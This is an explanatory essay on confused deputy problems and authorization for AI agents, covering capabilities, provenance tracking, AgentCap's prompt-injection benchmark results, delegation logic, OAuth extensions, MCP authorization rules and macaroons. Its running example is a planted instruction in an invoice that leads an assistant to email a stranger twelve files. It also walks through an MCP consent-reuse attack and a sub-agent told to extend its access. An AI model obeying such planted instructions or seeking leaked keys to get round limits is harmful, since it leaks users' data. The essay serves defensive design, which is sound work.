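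The deputy could also check whether the party that supplied the name has permission to use it. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list thread, Alan Karp objected that a deputy may not be allowed to know this. For example, privacy law may forbid it from learning who has access to a medical record. The check would also be wrong when the compiler writes its statistics, because it does so on its own behalf, not the customer's.

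Jonas Sicking raised a different problem. Web developers often send all their requests through one shared library, which could attach the same secret to every request and so recreate ambient authority. In a December 2009 reply, Close agreed that poor design could undo the protection. He recommended that each permission name its target, as in "delete this file", rather than apply to whatever identifier the request contains.

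Stachowiak (2009) doubted that the formal differences always outweighed practical concerns. Websites already relied on cookies, which browsers attach to requests automatically, and nobody had another practical way to keep people logged in.

Close's argument holds for a service that knows only the sender, the operation and the name. It does not rule out every system that uses access control lists, because a request can carry more information, such as whom the sender is acting for. The sender then has to supply that information correctly for each request, which is close to choosing a permission.

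### Revocation, confinement and auditing

Miller and colleagues argue that whoever grants a capability can later make it useless, in answer to critics who have long said that capabilities can't be taken back. Suppose Ana gives her assistant a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the invoice folder, instead of one for the folder itself. She keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. When she uses it, the assistant and any helper it shared its capability with still hold that capability, but their requests through it no longer reach the folder. David Redell described this design in 1974. Heiser adds that revocation is easy when the operating system keeps each program's capability list.

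The confinement objection is that programs can pass capabilities to anyone, so an institution can't stop secrets from leaking. In 1984 W. E. Boebert illustrated it with a low-clearance program, a high-clearance program, and a file at each level. The low program stores its capability for writing to the low file in that file, which the high program is allowed to read. The high program reads the capability, then uses it to copy secrets from the high file into the low one.

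The attack works only if capabilities can be passed wherever data can. KeyKOS and most other capability systems keep the two separate, so permission to read data from a file doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it. And a program can pass a capability to another program only if it already holds a capability for reaching that program. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that such a system can enforce Boebert's rule.

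They concede that the objection applies to systems where a capability is just a string of characters. Web-keys and many of the access keys that AI agents use are like this. A model that can read such a key can also copy it into an email, so an attacker could plant an instruction asking for the key itself.

Capability systems can support auditing, but designers have to add it, a subject *Capability Myths Demolished* doesn't discuss. A service that uses an access control list has to identify the sender of each request, so it can log the name. If a service checks only for a valid capability, it may have no name to log. In 2007 Miller, Jed Donnelley and Karp proposed a remedy in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, which Miller cited in the web standards debate. Their protocol associates messages with identities, so that a service can log requests and restrict a party that misbehaves.

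### Android apps as deputies

The confused deputy problem reappeared on phones, where each app has its own permissions and apps can ask each other for services. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it. For example, an app without permission to change the phone's Wi-Fi setting could send a message to the Settings app, which would change it.

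The researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that more than a third had permissions for sensitive resources and also accepted requests from other apps. This made them possible deputies, though not necessarily faulty ones. They also found 15 vulnerabilities in five of the apps that came with Android.

Their defense, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged one. If D is the deputy's set of permissions and C the caller's, the deputy continues with

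D ∩ C.

The Settings app could then no longer change the Wi-Fi setting for an app that lacks that permission.

The rule is too strict for a deputy that has work of its own to do. Applied to Hardy's compiler, it would protect the billing records but also stop the compiler from updating its statistics file, because the customer can't write to that file either. It would restrict Ana's assistant even more. If reading the stranger's invoice counted as receiving a message from him, the assistant would have only the stranger's permissions. He has none, so the assistant could not email the accountant.

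### Is prompt injection a confused deputy problem?

Karp defines the problem in one sentence: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." The theft of Ana's folder seems to fit, and most of Hardy's story has a counterpart:

| Hardy's compiler | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Tymshare lets the compiler write in SYSX so that it can keep statistics. | Ana lets the assistant read the folder and send mail so that it can deliver a summary. |
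| A customer supplies the name of the billing file. | A stranger supplies an email address and an instruction to send every file. |
| The operating system confirms that the compiler may write in SYSX. | The folder and the mail service confirm that the assistant may read and send. |
| The compiler overwrites the billing records. | The assistant sends the stranger twelve invoices. |

The comparison correctly locates the weakness in the permission checks, which do not establish whose purpose the assistant is serving. It also suggests a useful repair, in which the mail tool accepts only capabilities for particular recipients, not typed addresses. If Ana's harness supplies a capability only for her accountant, the assistant can't send anything to the stranger, because the stranger's address is only text.

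But the two cases differ in where the confusion arises. The compiler had permissions from two parties and mistakenly used Tymshare's for the customer's file. Switching to the customer's permissions corrected this, because they did not cover the billing records. The assistant has no permissions from the stranger. The emails to the accountant and the stranger both rely on Ana's permissions, so the mail service will accept both if the assistant declares that it is acting for Ana.

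The customer could change only the name of the compiler's output file, whereas a planted instruction can change both the operation the assistant requests and its target, because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

The capability solution is weaker for AI agents. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority lets a program avoid confusion but does not guarantee that it will. The program still has to use each capability for its intended purpose. A compiler's programmer can build this into the code by using one variable for the statistics file and another for the debugging file. But an agent chooses which capability to use as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

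Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities are insufficient even for ordinary programs. By their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of two things is true of every protected file:

- Nothing the attacker does can affect the file's final contents.
- The attacker could have written those contents directly.

Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler because the attacker can't pass it a reference to a file he has no permission to write. They do not stop an attack on a program that already has a reference to the file and writes contents supplied by the attacker. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a web server that copies a visitor's malicious text into a database.

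The assistant has the same weakness when it writes to the accountant. It properly holds a capability for that address, so planted text could cause it to send the accountant a false total. Prompt injection therefore produces confused deputies, but capabilities prevent only the attacks that need a resource the agent has no capability for.

Rajani and colleagues' remedy is to track provenance, meaning where each value came from. Their system labels a value with the least trusted principal whose data went into it. Before a write, it compares the labels with the owner of the target:

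min(label of the reference, label of the value) ≥ owner of the target.

(Here "min" stands for the paper's more general operation, since the labels need not form a single scale.) A system that tracks only direct copying misses some attacks. If a program writes 41 when the attacker's setting is "true" and 42 when it is "false", the attacker controls the result without supplying either number. Tracking such indirect influence as well prevents every attack in the paper's model, but requires more processing.

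A strict version would also block useful work. The compiler's billing records have to depend on the customer's source code, since a longer program costs more to compile. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a particular step, deliberately accepting the outside influence. Ana's summary would also need an endorsement, because its figures come from the suppliers' invoices.

### AgentCap: capabilities and the source of each argument

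Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combined capabilities with a limited form of provenance tracking for AI agents. CaMeL and similar systems apply such tracking more widely. In AgentCap, a developer writes a policy in advance, and each tool call then goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes a call and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay bill".
2. A policy engine checks the request, including the source of any sensitive argument.
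3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action, resource and intent. The token expires soon and covers a limited number of calls.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance, and the policy marks the recipient as a sensitive argument. Other rules can forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions in the same session. An agent can also pass a narrower token to another agent.

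The token differs from Hardy's capability in that it identifies the action and resource but not the recipient. The protection therefore depends on the software around the agent submitting the same arguments that the engine checked, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass this software. The gateway also checks which agent presents the token, so a stranger who obtained a copy could not simply use it.

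So that AgentCap can check sources, the developer marks the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. AgentCap rejects a sensitive argument if its value appears only in untrusted text. The assistant can use the accountant's address if it appears in Ana's request or address book. The stranger's address appears only in the seventh invoice, so AgentCap would block the email. It would also block a payment to a new supplier whose account number appears only on a genuine invoice, unless Ana confirmed the number elsewhere.

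The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal one closes 1 percent of the gap to 1. After two bad calls the agent loses permission to change anything, and after three AgentCap confines it to a sandbox. This could help an attacker, because the sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. A single refused call would block them until about 79 normal calls had restored the score.

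Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
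| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each measured check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

They also ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 59.6 percent of tasks under attack, a much larger drop than Shi and colleagues had found in their own tests. A model wrote Progent's policies during the test, and they often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not predicted. AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because its developers wrote a policy for each part of the benchmark after reading the user task descriptions.

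The results don't show how much of the protection comes from the capabilities, since the benchmark tests did not include a version without the source check. A smaller experiment suggests that short-lived tokens add little on their own. Full AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in a planted attack, while a version that limited only the tokens' lifetime and number of uses let eight calls through before the permitted uses ran out.

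Each benchmark result comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted their methods to AgentCap. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive. Others used a marked argument whose value came from a field that the developer had forgotten to label as untrusted. The rest needed no tool call, because the attacker's goal was to change what the agent told its user.

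## Delegation: acting for someone without acting as them

A service that relies on an access control list can make better decisions if each request shows whom the sender is acting for and the service has some reason to believe it. In the early 1990s, researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, worked out rules for this on networks where a request might pass through several machines that the receiving server did not trust equally. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) wanted such a request to be identified to the server as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just from Abadi.

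### A logic of who said what

Their logic deals with principals and the statements they make. A request such as "read invoice 7" counts as a statement. The logic uses four expressions:

- A says s: a server can proceed as though principal A had made the statement s.
- A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B: if A says s, then B says s.
- A quoting B, written A | B: (A | B) says s if A says that B says s. B may never have said it, because A could be mistaken or lying.
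- A for B: (A for B) says s if A says that B says s, and B has authorized A to act as its delegate.

The account of "for" comes from *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994), which describes a system built on the logic.

A person can't make a statement to a computer directly. The statement arrives on a channel, such as the wire from a keyboard or a message signed with a secret key, and the server has to work out whom that channel speaks for. It does so with certificates, which are signed statements, and with the hand-off rule:

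if A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

In other words, Ana can let anyone speak for her. Lampson and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that the other party could get the same effect by asking Ana to make each statement herself, provided she was available. Anyone who already speaks for Ana can also hand off her authority. Delegation has a similar rule:

if A says ((B | A) ⇒ (B for A)), then (B | A) ⇒ (B for A).

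Suppose the access control list of Ana's mail account contains the entry "Assistant for Ana: send". The assistant signs its requests with a key K, and r is the request to send the summary to the accountant. The mail service can reason as follows:

1. Ana says ((Assistant | Ana) ⇒ (Assistant for Ana)). She signed this certificate when she set up the assistant.
2. (Assistant | Ana) ⇒ (Assistant for Ana), from line 1 and the delegation rule.
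3. K says Ana says r. This is the request as it arrives.
4. K ⇒ Assistant. A certification authority, which the service trusts to say whose key is whose, has signed a certificate to this effect.
5. (Assistant | Ana) says r, from lines 3 and 4.
6. (Assistant for Ana) says r, from lines 2 and 5.

Line 6 matches the entry on the list, so the service sends the message. (Line 1 depends on a certificate for Ana's own key in the same way that line 5 depends on line 4.)

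Ana could have signed a simpler certificate, "Assistant ⇒ Ana". The service would then have concluded that Ana herself says r, and that conclusion would not have mentioned the assistant. Wobber and colleagues write that with "for", the identity of the delegate "is not forgotten".

The derivation is equally valid if r is a request to send twelve invoices to the stranger. Line 3 requires only that the assistant attribute the request to Ana, and under line 1 the service accepts such attributions.

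A narrower delegation would help. Lampson and colleagues mention weaker forms of "speaks for" that apply only to some statements, such as requests to read or requests about one file. If Ana let the assistant act for her only in sending mail to the accountant, line 2 would not cover the stranger's address.

The hand-off rule also needs limits. In the logic, each member of a group speaks for the group. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben belongs to the group Staff. He could say that the stranger speaks for Staff, and the rule would make that true. Lampson and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the general rule is too powerful in such cases, and that assuming only particular instances of it would be better.

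### Taos: delegation as an operating-system service

Wobber and colleagues built the logic into Taos, an operating system that ran on Digital's Firefly computers. On each machine, a component called the authentication agent (unrelated to AI agents) kept credentials and checked certificates, so application programmers did not have to deal with the formulas.

Taos treated even a login as a delegation. When a machine started, it used its permanent private key to sign a certificate for a new temporary key, which represented only that machine in the role of the operating system it had loaded. The operating system never obtained the permanent private key. When a user named Bob logged in, he used his own key to sign a certificate that let the machine act for him. A file server received his requests as coming from "(Vax4 as OS) for Bob", which names the machine, the operating system and the user.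 The server could therefore treat Bob's requests differently if he logged in on a machine it didn't trust.

Programs obtained new identities by calling a few procedures. If Ana and her assistant each had a process running on Taos, the delegation would go like this:

1. The assistant's process gives Ana's process a reference to the assistant's identity.
2. Ana's process calls Delegate with her authority and that reference, then sends the result to the assistant.
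3. The assistant can check which identity it is about to receive. It then calls Claim, and can make requests as "Assistant for Ana".

If Ana's process discards the delegation or stops running, the assistant loses the authority within 30 minutes at most.

A process could also call AdoptRole to give up some of its rights. The operating system used this procedure when it started certain trusted programs. It confirmed that the program file was certified, then gave the program a role such as "telnet-server", with fewer rights than the system itself had. Certifying the file was informative because its code determined what the program would do, which is not true of an AI agent's code.

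The Taos interface requires the sender to specify which principal is making each statement, which gives programs the choice that Hardy's compiler originally lacked. Wobber and colleagues could have added a default, as Unix does, but they left it out. A single message could list several files to delete and a different principal for each deletion.

### OAuth: consent, token, scope and audience

The machines that ran Taos shared a database of certified names, but Ana's assistant, her mail provider and her accountant's software come from different companies and have no such database. For years, users usually connected such services by giving one the password to another, which let it do anything they could do there.

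OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012, replaced the password with a token, a piece of data presented with a request as evidence of a grant. In the usual sequence, Ana's assistant gets access to her mail in five steps:

1. The assistant's software sends Ana's browser to the mail provider's authorization server. The request identifies the software and lists the scopes it wants, such as "send mail".
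2. Ana logs in with the provider, so the assistant never receives her password. The provider shows her which software is asking and for what, and she consents.
3. The provider sends her browser back to the assistant's software with a code that works once and expires quickly.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token, and proves that it is the same software that started the process.
5. The software includes the token in each request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the operation.

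A token can also specify its audience, the service meant to accept it. Suppose the assistant uses a hosted service to extract figures from scanned invoices and sends it a token for that purpose. If the token's audience is the extraction service, a dishonest operator there can't use the token to read Ana's mail, because the mail service will reject a token issued for another service.

The scope plays the same role as the weaker "speaks for" relation. But the mail provider decides which scopes exist, and it may offer nothing narrower than "send mail".

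OAuth also changes who signs the grant. In Taos, Ana signs the delegation with her own key. The certification authority only has to certify which key belongs to whom, and it can stay offline while people use its certificates. In OAuth, the authorization server signs the token as evidence that Ana agreed. This spares Ana from managing a key, but everyone who accepts the tokens has to trust that the server issues only tokens that match what she agreed to.

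### Delegation and impersonation in one token

A program that has a token for one service often needs a token for another. The IETF's token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), specifies how the program can present the token it has to an authorization server and request a new one. The request can include one token for the subject, the person on whose behalf the program is asking, and another for the actor, the party that will use the new token.

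The standard distinguishes two results. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so within that service the assistant is indistinguishable from her. Under delegation, the token identifies Ana and also states that the assistant is acting for her. The contents of a delegation token might look like this, with simplified names:

```
{
  "iss": "ana-login-service",
  "aud": "mail-service",
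  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

In this token, "iss" is the server that issued it, "aud" is its audience, "sub" is the subject, Ana, and "act" is the actor, her assistant. The "exp" field is the token's expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The token carries roughly the information in "Assistant for Ana" because it includes the "act" line, without which it would be an impersonation token. The standard also defines a "may_act" field, which records in advance who is allowed to act for the subject, much as Ana's signed certificate does in line 1 of the derivation.

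If the assistant uses an impersonation token to send twelve invoices to a stranger, the mail service's log shows that Ana sent them. With a delegation token, the log can show that the assistant sent them on her behalf. The service can also apply stricter rules to the assistant than to Ana, for example by letting only Ana send attachments to new addresses.

A service that reads "sub" but ignores "act" treats the assistant as Ana, even though the token is correct. An ordinary OAuth token often records which software Ana approved, but thousands of customers may use the same software, so the token may not identify which agent made a request.

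### How agents get access now

Many deployments never reach this choice. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, two of the institute's identity specialists describe how people give agents access in practice, and they consider most of these methods old mistakes.

The simplest way to delegate is to give the agent one's own password or key. The service then cannot tell the agent from the person, which is especially harmful in finance and health care, where records need to show who did what. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account is convenient for writing software or making presentations, but the agent again acts as the user and can access everything the user can.

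Another common practice is to give the agent an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as evidence that the caller may use the service. These keys often never expire and give access to the whole service. NIST points out that they do not prove identity, because anyone who has a key can use it, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent looking for another way to finish its task may find a key there.

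An organization that moves to newer protocols can still issue tokens that grant far too much access. The post also warns against relying on constant approval requests, because people soon grant them without reading. MCP adds a related risk by letting a server ask the user for more information partway through a task. If the user gives the server a password, the result is impersonation again. MCP's rules warn against using this feature to request sensitive information.

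NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A company can do this for its own agents with existing tools such as SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to running programs. A shop or bank has a harder job with a customer's agent, because it doesn't control the agent's identity and may not realize it is dealing with an agent if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

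Convenience explains much of the problem. A reader from Atsign, which develops its own identity system, commented that each bad practice exists because it was the quickest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon. According to the post, consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Tokens that a thief cannot use

Replacing an API key with an OAuth token limits the damage from theft, since the token can expire soon and grant less access. But most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which, like web-keys, work for anyone who presents them.

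Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension the IETF published in 2023, ties a token to a key. The assistant's software creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software signs a short statement that includes the operation, the address of the service and the time. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who obtains only the token can't produce the signature.

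This protects Ana only if her harness keeps the secret key where neither the model nor its tools can read it. It also doesn't stop the original attack. If the stranger persuades the model to request an email with twelve attachments, the harness signs that request like any other. The proof of possession is valid because the request did come from the software that received the token.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The August post had already argued that organizations could start right away, because short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience are available today.

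### Asking for one email instead of all mail

The stranger's email calls for a different extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), also from 2023. With RAR, an application can ask for a structured description of what it wants to do in place of a general scope. The assistant's request might contain:

```
{
  "type": "email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["accountant"],
  "attachments": false
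}
```

The mail provider can show Ana these details when it asks for her consent, then include them in the token or make them available to the mail service. If the service enforces them, it will block any message to the stranger, regardless of the model's output. A message to the accountant could still contain false or excessive information.

RAR standardizes only the general structure of a request. "Type" and "actions" are standard fields, but the mail provider has to define and enforce "recipients" and "attachments" itself. The free-form field in The Open Group's interface had the same weakness. Unless mail providers agree on a vocabulary, the assistant's developer has to learn a different one for each provider.

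### MCP's authorization rules

MCP uses OAuth for servers that an application reaches over the web, while a server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings. Authorization is optional in both cases.

Since its June 2025 revision, MCP's specification has treated the server as an OAuth resource. An application must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different audience. The server also must not pass the application's token on to another service. If Ana's assistant calls an MCP server that calls her mail provider, the server needs a separate token for the mail provider. Otherwise one token would have to work in both places, and the mail provider would have trouble telling whether the assistant or the server was calling.

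Another rule deals with a confused deputy that can arise before any model is involved. Suppose an MCP server connects many AI applications to Ana's mail provider. The provider knows the server by a single identifier, however many applications use it. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. Ana connects her assistant through the server and consents on the mail provider's site. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the server.
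2. The attacker registers an application of his own with the server, with a return address that he controls, and sends Ana a link that starts a new authorization.
3. Ana clicks the link. The provider recognizes the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a code to the server.
4. The server completes the process and sends its own code to the attacker's return address. He exchanges it for a token and can now reach Ana's mail through the server.

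Ana agreed to let the server use her mail for her assistant, but the server used that consent for someone else's application. The specification therefore requires such a server to ask Ana about each newly registered application before sending her to the mail provider. This problem is almost the same as Hardy's, and asking again solves it because Ana never approved the attacker's application. The rule does not help with the seventh invoice, because Ana did approve the assistant that reads it.

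### Proposals for agent identity

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published by South, Marro and colleagues in January 2025, proposes a way to add agents to OAuth using three tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth. The second identifies and describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, issued by the user, that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check all three to establish which agent is acting, for whom, and within what limits.

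This proposal is closer to Taos than ordinary OAuth is, because the user issues the delegation as a separate statement. It also depends on users being able to state good limits. They write the limits in ordinary language, and software translates them into precise rules. The translation can be wrong, so someone has to review the rules before the agent starts.

South later edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025. The report concludes that existing standards work reasonably well when one organization runs the agent and controls the services it uses. They work less well when an agent crosses between organizations, works for a long time without its user, or passes work to other agents, which raises the separate problem of narrowing authority along a chain. The report recommends explicit delegation over impersonation. It also warns that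 an agent operating a web browser can avoid these controls altogether because it uses its user's logged-in session.

In comments to NIST in March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that agents and their users expect fine-grained answers from identity and access management systems, but many organizations are still deploying the systems that would provide them.

Other proposals are still Internet-Drafts at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and submission alone doesn't imply endorsement. Two unrelated drafts are both named AAuth.

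Rosenberg and White's AAuth is for agents that people reach by telephone or text message. A caller can't click through a consent screen, so the agent asks for personal details in conversation and exchanges them for a token with a limited scope. A language model might invent a detail or confuse one caller with another, and so give the caller access to someone else's account. The draft's main security concern is preventing such errors from leading to impersonation.

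The other AAuth comes from Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. In OAuth, a developer usually has to register an application with a service before anyone can use the two together. Hardt's protocol gives each agent its own identity and key. The agent signs every request, so a service can recognize it without prior registration and ask for a person's authorization when necessary. This suits an agent that discovers a useful service mid-task, but it requires services to adopt a new protocol. Rosenberg and White's extension requires much less change.

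*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a 2026 draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) without defining a new protocol. AIMS is built mostly from OAuth, SPIFFE and related work on identities for running programs. In AIMS, an agent is a workload, a running piece of software that needs an identifier, credentials that expire and permission to act. The draft treats fixed API keys as unsuitable for identifying agents, for much the same reasons as NIST.

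These drafts solve different problems, so they are only partly rivals. A company could organize its own agents as AIMS describes and still need something like Rosenberg and White's AAuth for customers who call by phone. Hardt's AAuth competes with AIMS more directly, because it assumes that agents need a new way to identify themselves to services, while AIMS assumes that existing mechanisms are mostly sufficient.

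### Do existing identity standards suffice?

NIST wants new work to build on the existing standards. Stolen and long-lived tokens caused serious incidents well before AI agents, and identity specialists have spent decades developing remedies. A new protocol would not help a company that stores its keys in a text file. According to the August post, the existing standards will still have to evolve, and several extensions are in progress.

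*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) takes the opposite view. It calls OAuth, OpenID Connect and the older login standard SAML "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of cooperating agents. It argues that these protocols suit people and machines with fixed identities, whereas agents may exist only briefly and depend heavily on one another. Brief existence is a weaker objection than it seems, because Taos gave every login session its own identity in the 1990s, and companies already issue short-lived credentials to programs that run for a few minutes.

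Agents' dependence on one another is a more serious difficulty. In a comment on the NIST post, a reader from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argued that an agent inherits the trustworthiness of the organization that runs it, including its staff, key management and policy systems. Any service that accepts the agent relies on all of these, and the dependencies accumulate as agents from several organizations work together. The logic of Lampson and colleagues can express each dependency as an assumption, such as the belief that a certification authority speaks for everyone it certifies, but it cannot make the assumption true. A new protocol would also need assumptions, and its supporters have to show that theirs are fewer or easier to check.

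Several other readers made a different criticism. One pointed out that authorization happens at one moment, and the agent may later switch tools or find another path to its goal. The agent can then do something its user never intended, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid. The theft of Ana's folder fits this description, and the remedy is a narrower grant, such as RAR allows, rather than better identification.

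Existing standards can therefore handle Ana's case if her mail provider implements the right extensions, and most of the remaining work is getting them adopted. The standards are less complete for an agent that deals with services its operator has never heard of. Many companies seem to take a similar view. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), those that answered a NIST request for information agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

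NIST hopes to test the question in practice. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds sample systems from commercial products to show how standards work together, and the concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents in February 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk, reported more than 600 formal responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post.

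The demonstration was still at the planning stage in November. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the project as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The center had published a summary of the responses and planned to release more material in stages, with no fixed deadline for feedback. It had not yet decided whether a demonstration or some other kind of guidance would be most useful.

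## Narrowing and withdrawing authority along a chain of agents

A delegation token can show that the assistant acts for Ana, but the assistant might not do all the work itself. It could start a sub-agent to read the invoices, and the sub-agent could pass the scanned ones to an outside service that extracts the figures. All three need some of Ana's authority, although she has dealt only with the assistant.

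Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds, and never more. Let A₀ be what Ana gives the assistant, A₁ what the assistant gives the sub-agent, and A₂ what the sub-agent gives the extraction service. The minimum requirement is

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

If every step obeys the rule, the chain can't give any agent more authority than Ana first granted, even an agent that joins later without her knowledge. A single exception breaks this limit, as when Zhang in the AWS example could create a user with access to storage that he couldn't use himself.

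### From SPKI certificates to macaroons

Digital certificates usually tie a name to a cryptographic key. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues designed a kind mainly for authorization and described it in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (RFC 2693, 1999). A Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) certificate can grant a permission directly to a key, without naming the person who holds it.

For checking, software reduces each certificate to five parts: the issuer, the subject who receives the permission, whether the subject may delegate it, the permission itself, and the period of validity. If Ana certifies the assistant and the assistant certifies the sub-agent, a server can combine the two certificates into one:

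(Ana, assistant, yes, A₁, V₁) + (assistant, sub-agent, no, A₂, V₂) → (Ana, sub-agent, no, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂).

The assistant can't give the sub-agent more authority than it has itself by writing a broader certificate. If the assistant may read the invoices until noon and certifies the sub-agent to read and write every file until midnight, the sub-agent may still only read the invoices until noon, because its authority is the intersection of the two permissions.

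Cloud services made little use of certificates of this kind. The server may have to search a store of certificates for a valid chain, and in the worst case the search time grows with the cube of the store's size. Web companies preferred bearer tokens, which are fast and simple but give every holder the same access. In 2014 Birgisson, Politz and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both in *Macaroons*. A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

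Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Someone without the key can't feasibly compute the string for a new message or work out the key from a string.

### Ten minutes in one folder

Suppose Ana's file service has issued the assistant a macaroon for all her business files. The service picked a secret key K, which it keeps to itself, and a public identifier, id, that lets it find K again. The macaroon consists of id and the signature

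s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

At 10:00 the assistant needs a sub-agent to read the invoices. Its harness adds three caveats, each time using the previous signature as the key:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = invoices")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 10:10")
```

The harness gives the sub-agent id, the text of the three caveats, and s₃. It keeps s₀, s₁ and s₂ back. When the sub-agent asks to read invoice 7 at 10:04, the file service does the following:

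1. It uses id to find K.
2. It recomputes the chain from K through the three caveats and confirms that the result equals s₃.
3. It checks each caveat against the request, which is for the right folder, only reads, and arrives before 10:10.

Suppose the sub-agent tries to follow a planted instruction to keep its access for longer. If it deletes the time caveat, the service will compute the signature over the two remaining caveats, which is s₂. The sub-agent would have to present s₂, but it has only s₃, and it cannot derive s₂ from s₃ without recovering an HMAC key from its output. Changing "10:10" to "18:00" also fails, because computing the new signature requires s₂ as the key.

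The sub-agent has s₃, so it can add a caveat using s₃ as the next key. For example, it could add "file = invoice 7" before passing the macaroon to the extraction service. Adding "time < 18:00" would have no effect, because every caveat has to hold and the earlier limit still applies.

This works only if the harness hides the assistant's original macaroon from the sub-agent. If the two agents share a memory that contains s₀, the sub-agent can use the original and ignore the caveats. The new macaroon is also a bearer token, so the sub-agent could email it to the stranger, who could then read the folder until 10:10. To prevent this, Birgisson and colleagues suggest adding caveats that tie a macaroon to a network address or to a key that only the intended client holds.

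The construction requires little computation. On the researchers' server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA public-key signature took 458. A public-key version of macaroons would also need a new key pair for each recipient, and generating one took 54 milliseconds. However, checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can forge one, so in practice only the issuing service can check it.

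The service also has to understand the caveats. It refuses any request with a caveat it can't confirm, so an unfamiliar caveat can only block work. A missing caveat is more dangerous. For example, if a read-only storage service later adds a delete operation, an old macaroon with no caveat limiting operations might authorize deletion. The service can avoid this by accepting delete requests only with newly issued macaroons.

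### What narrowing leaves open

Ana asks the assistant to buy one printer. The assistant delegates the search to two shopping agents and allows each to make one purchase. Neither agent has more authority than the assistant, but together they can buy two printers. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example to show that limiting each agent doesn't enforce a limit on the whole task.

AgentCap's delegation rule has this gap. A parent token has an action a, a resource r, a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and a number d of further delegations allowed. Its child must satisfy

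a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

If the assistant's budget is one purchase, two children can each have a budget of one and pass the test, because the rule compares each child with its parent but doesn't compare the children's total with the parent's budget.

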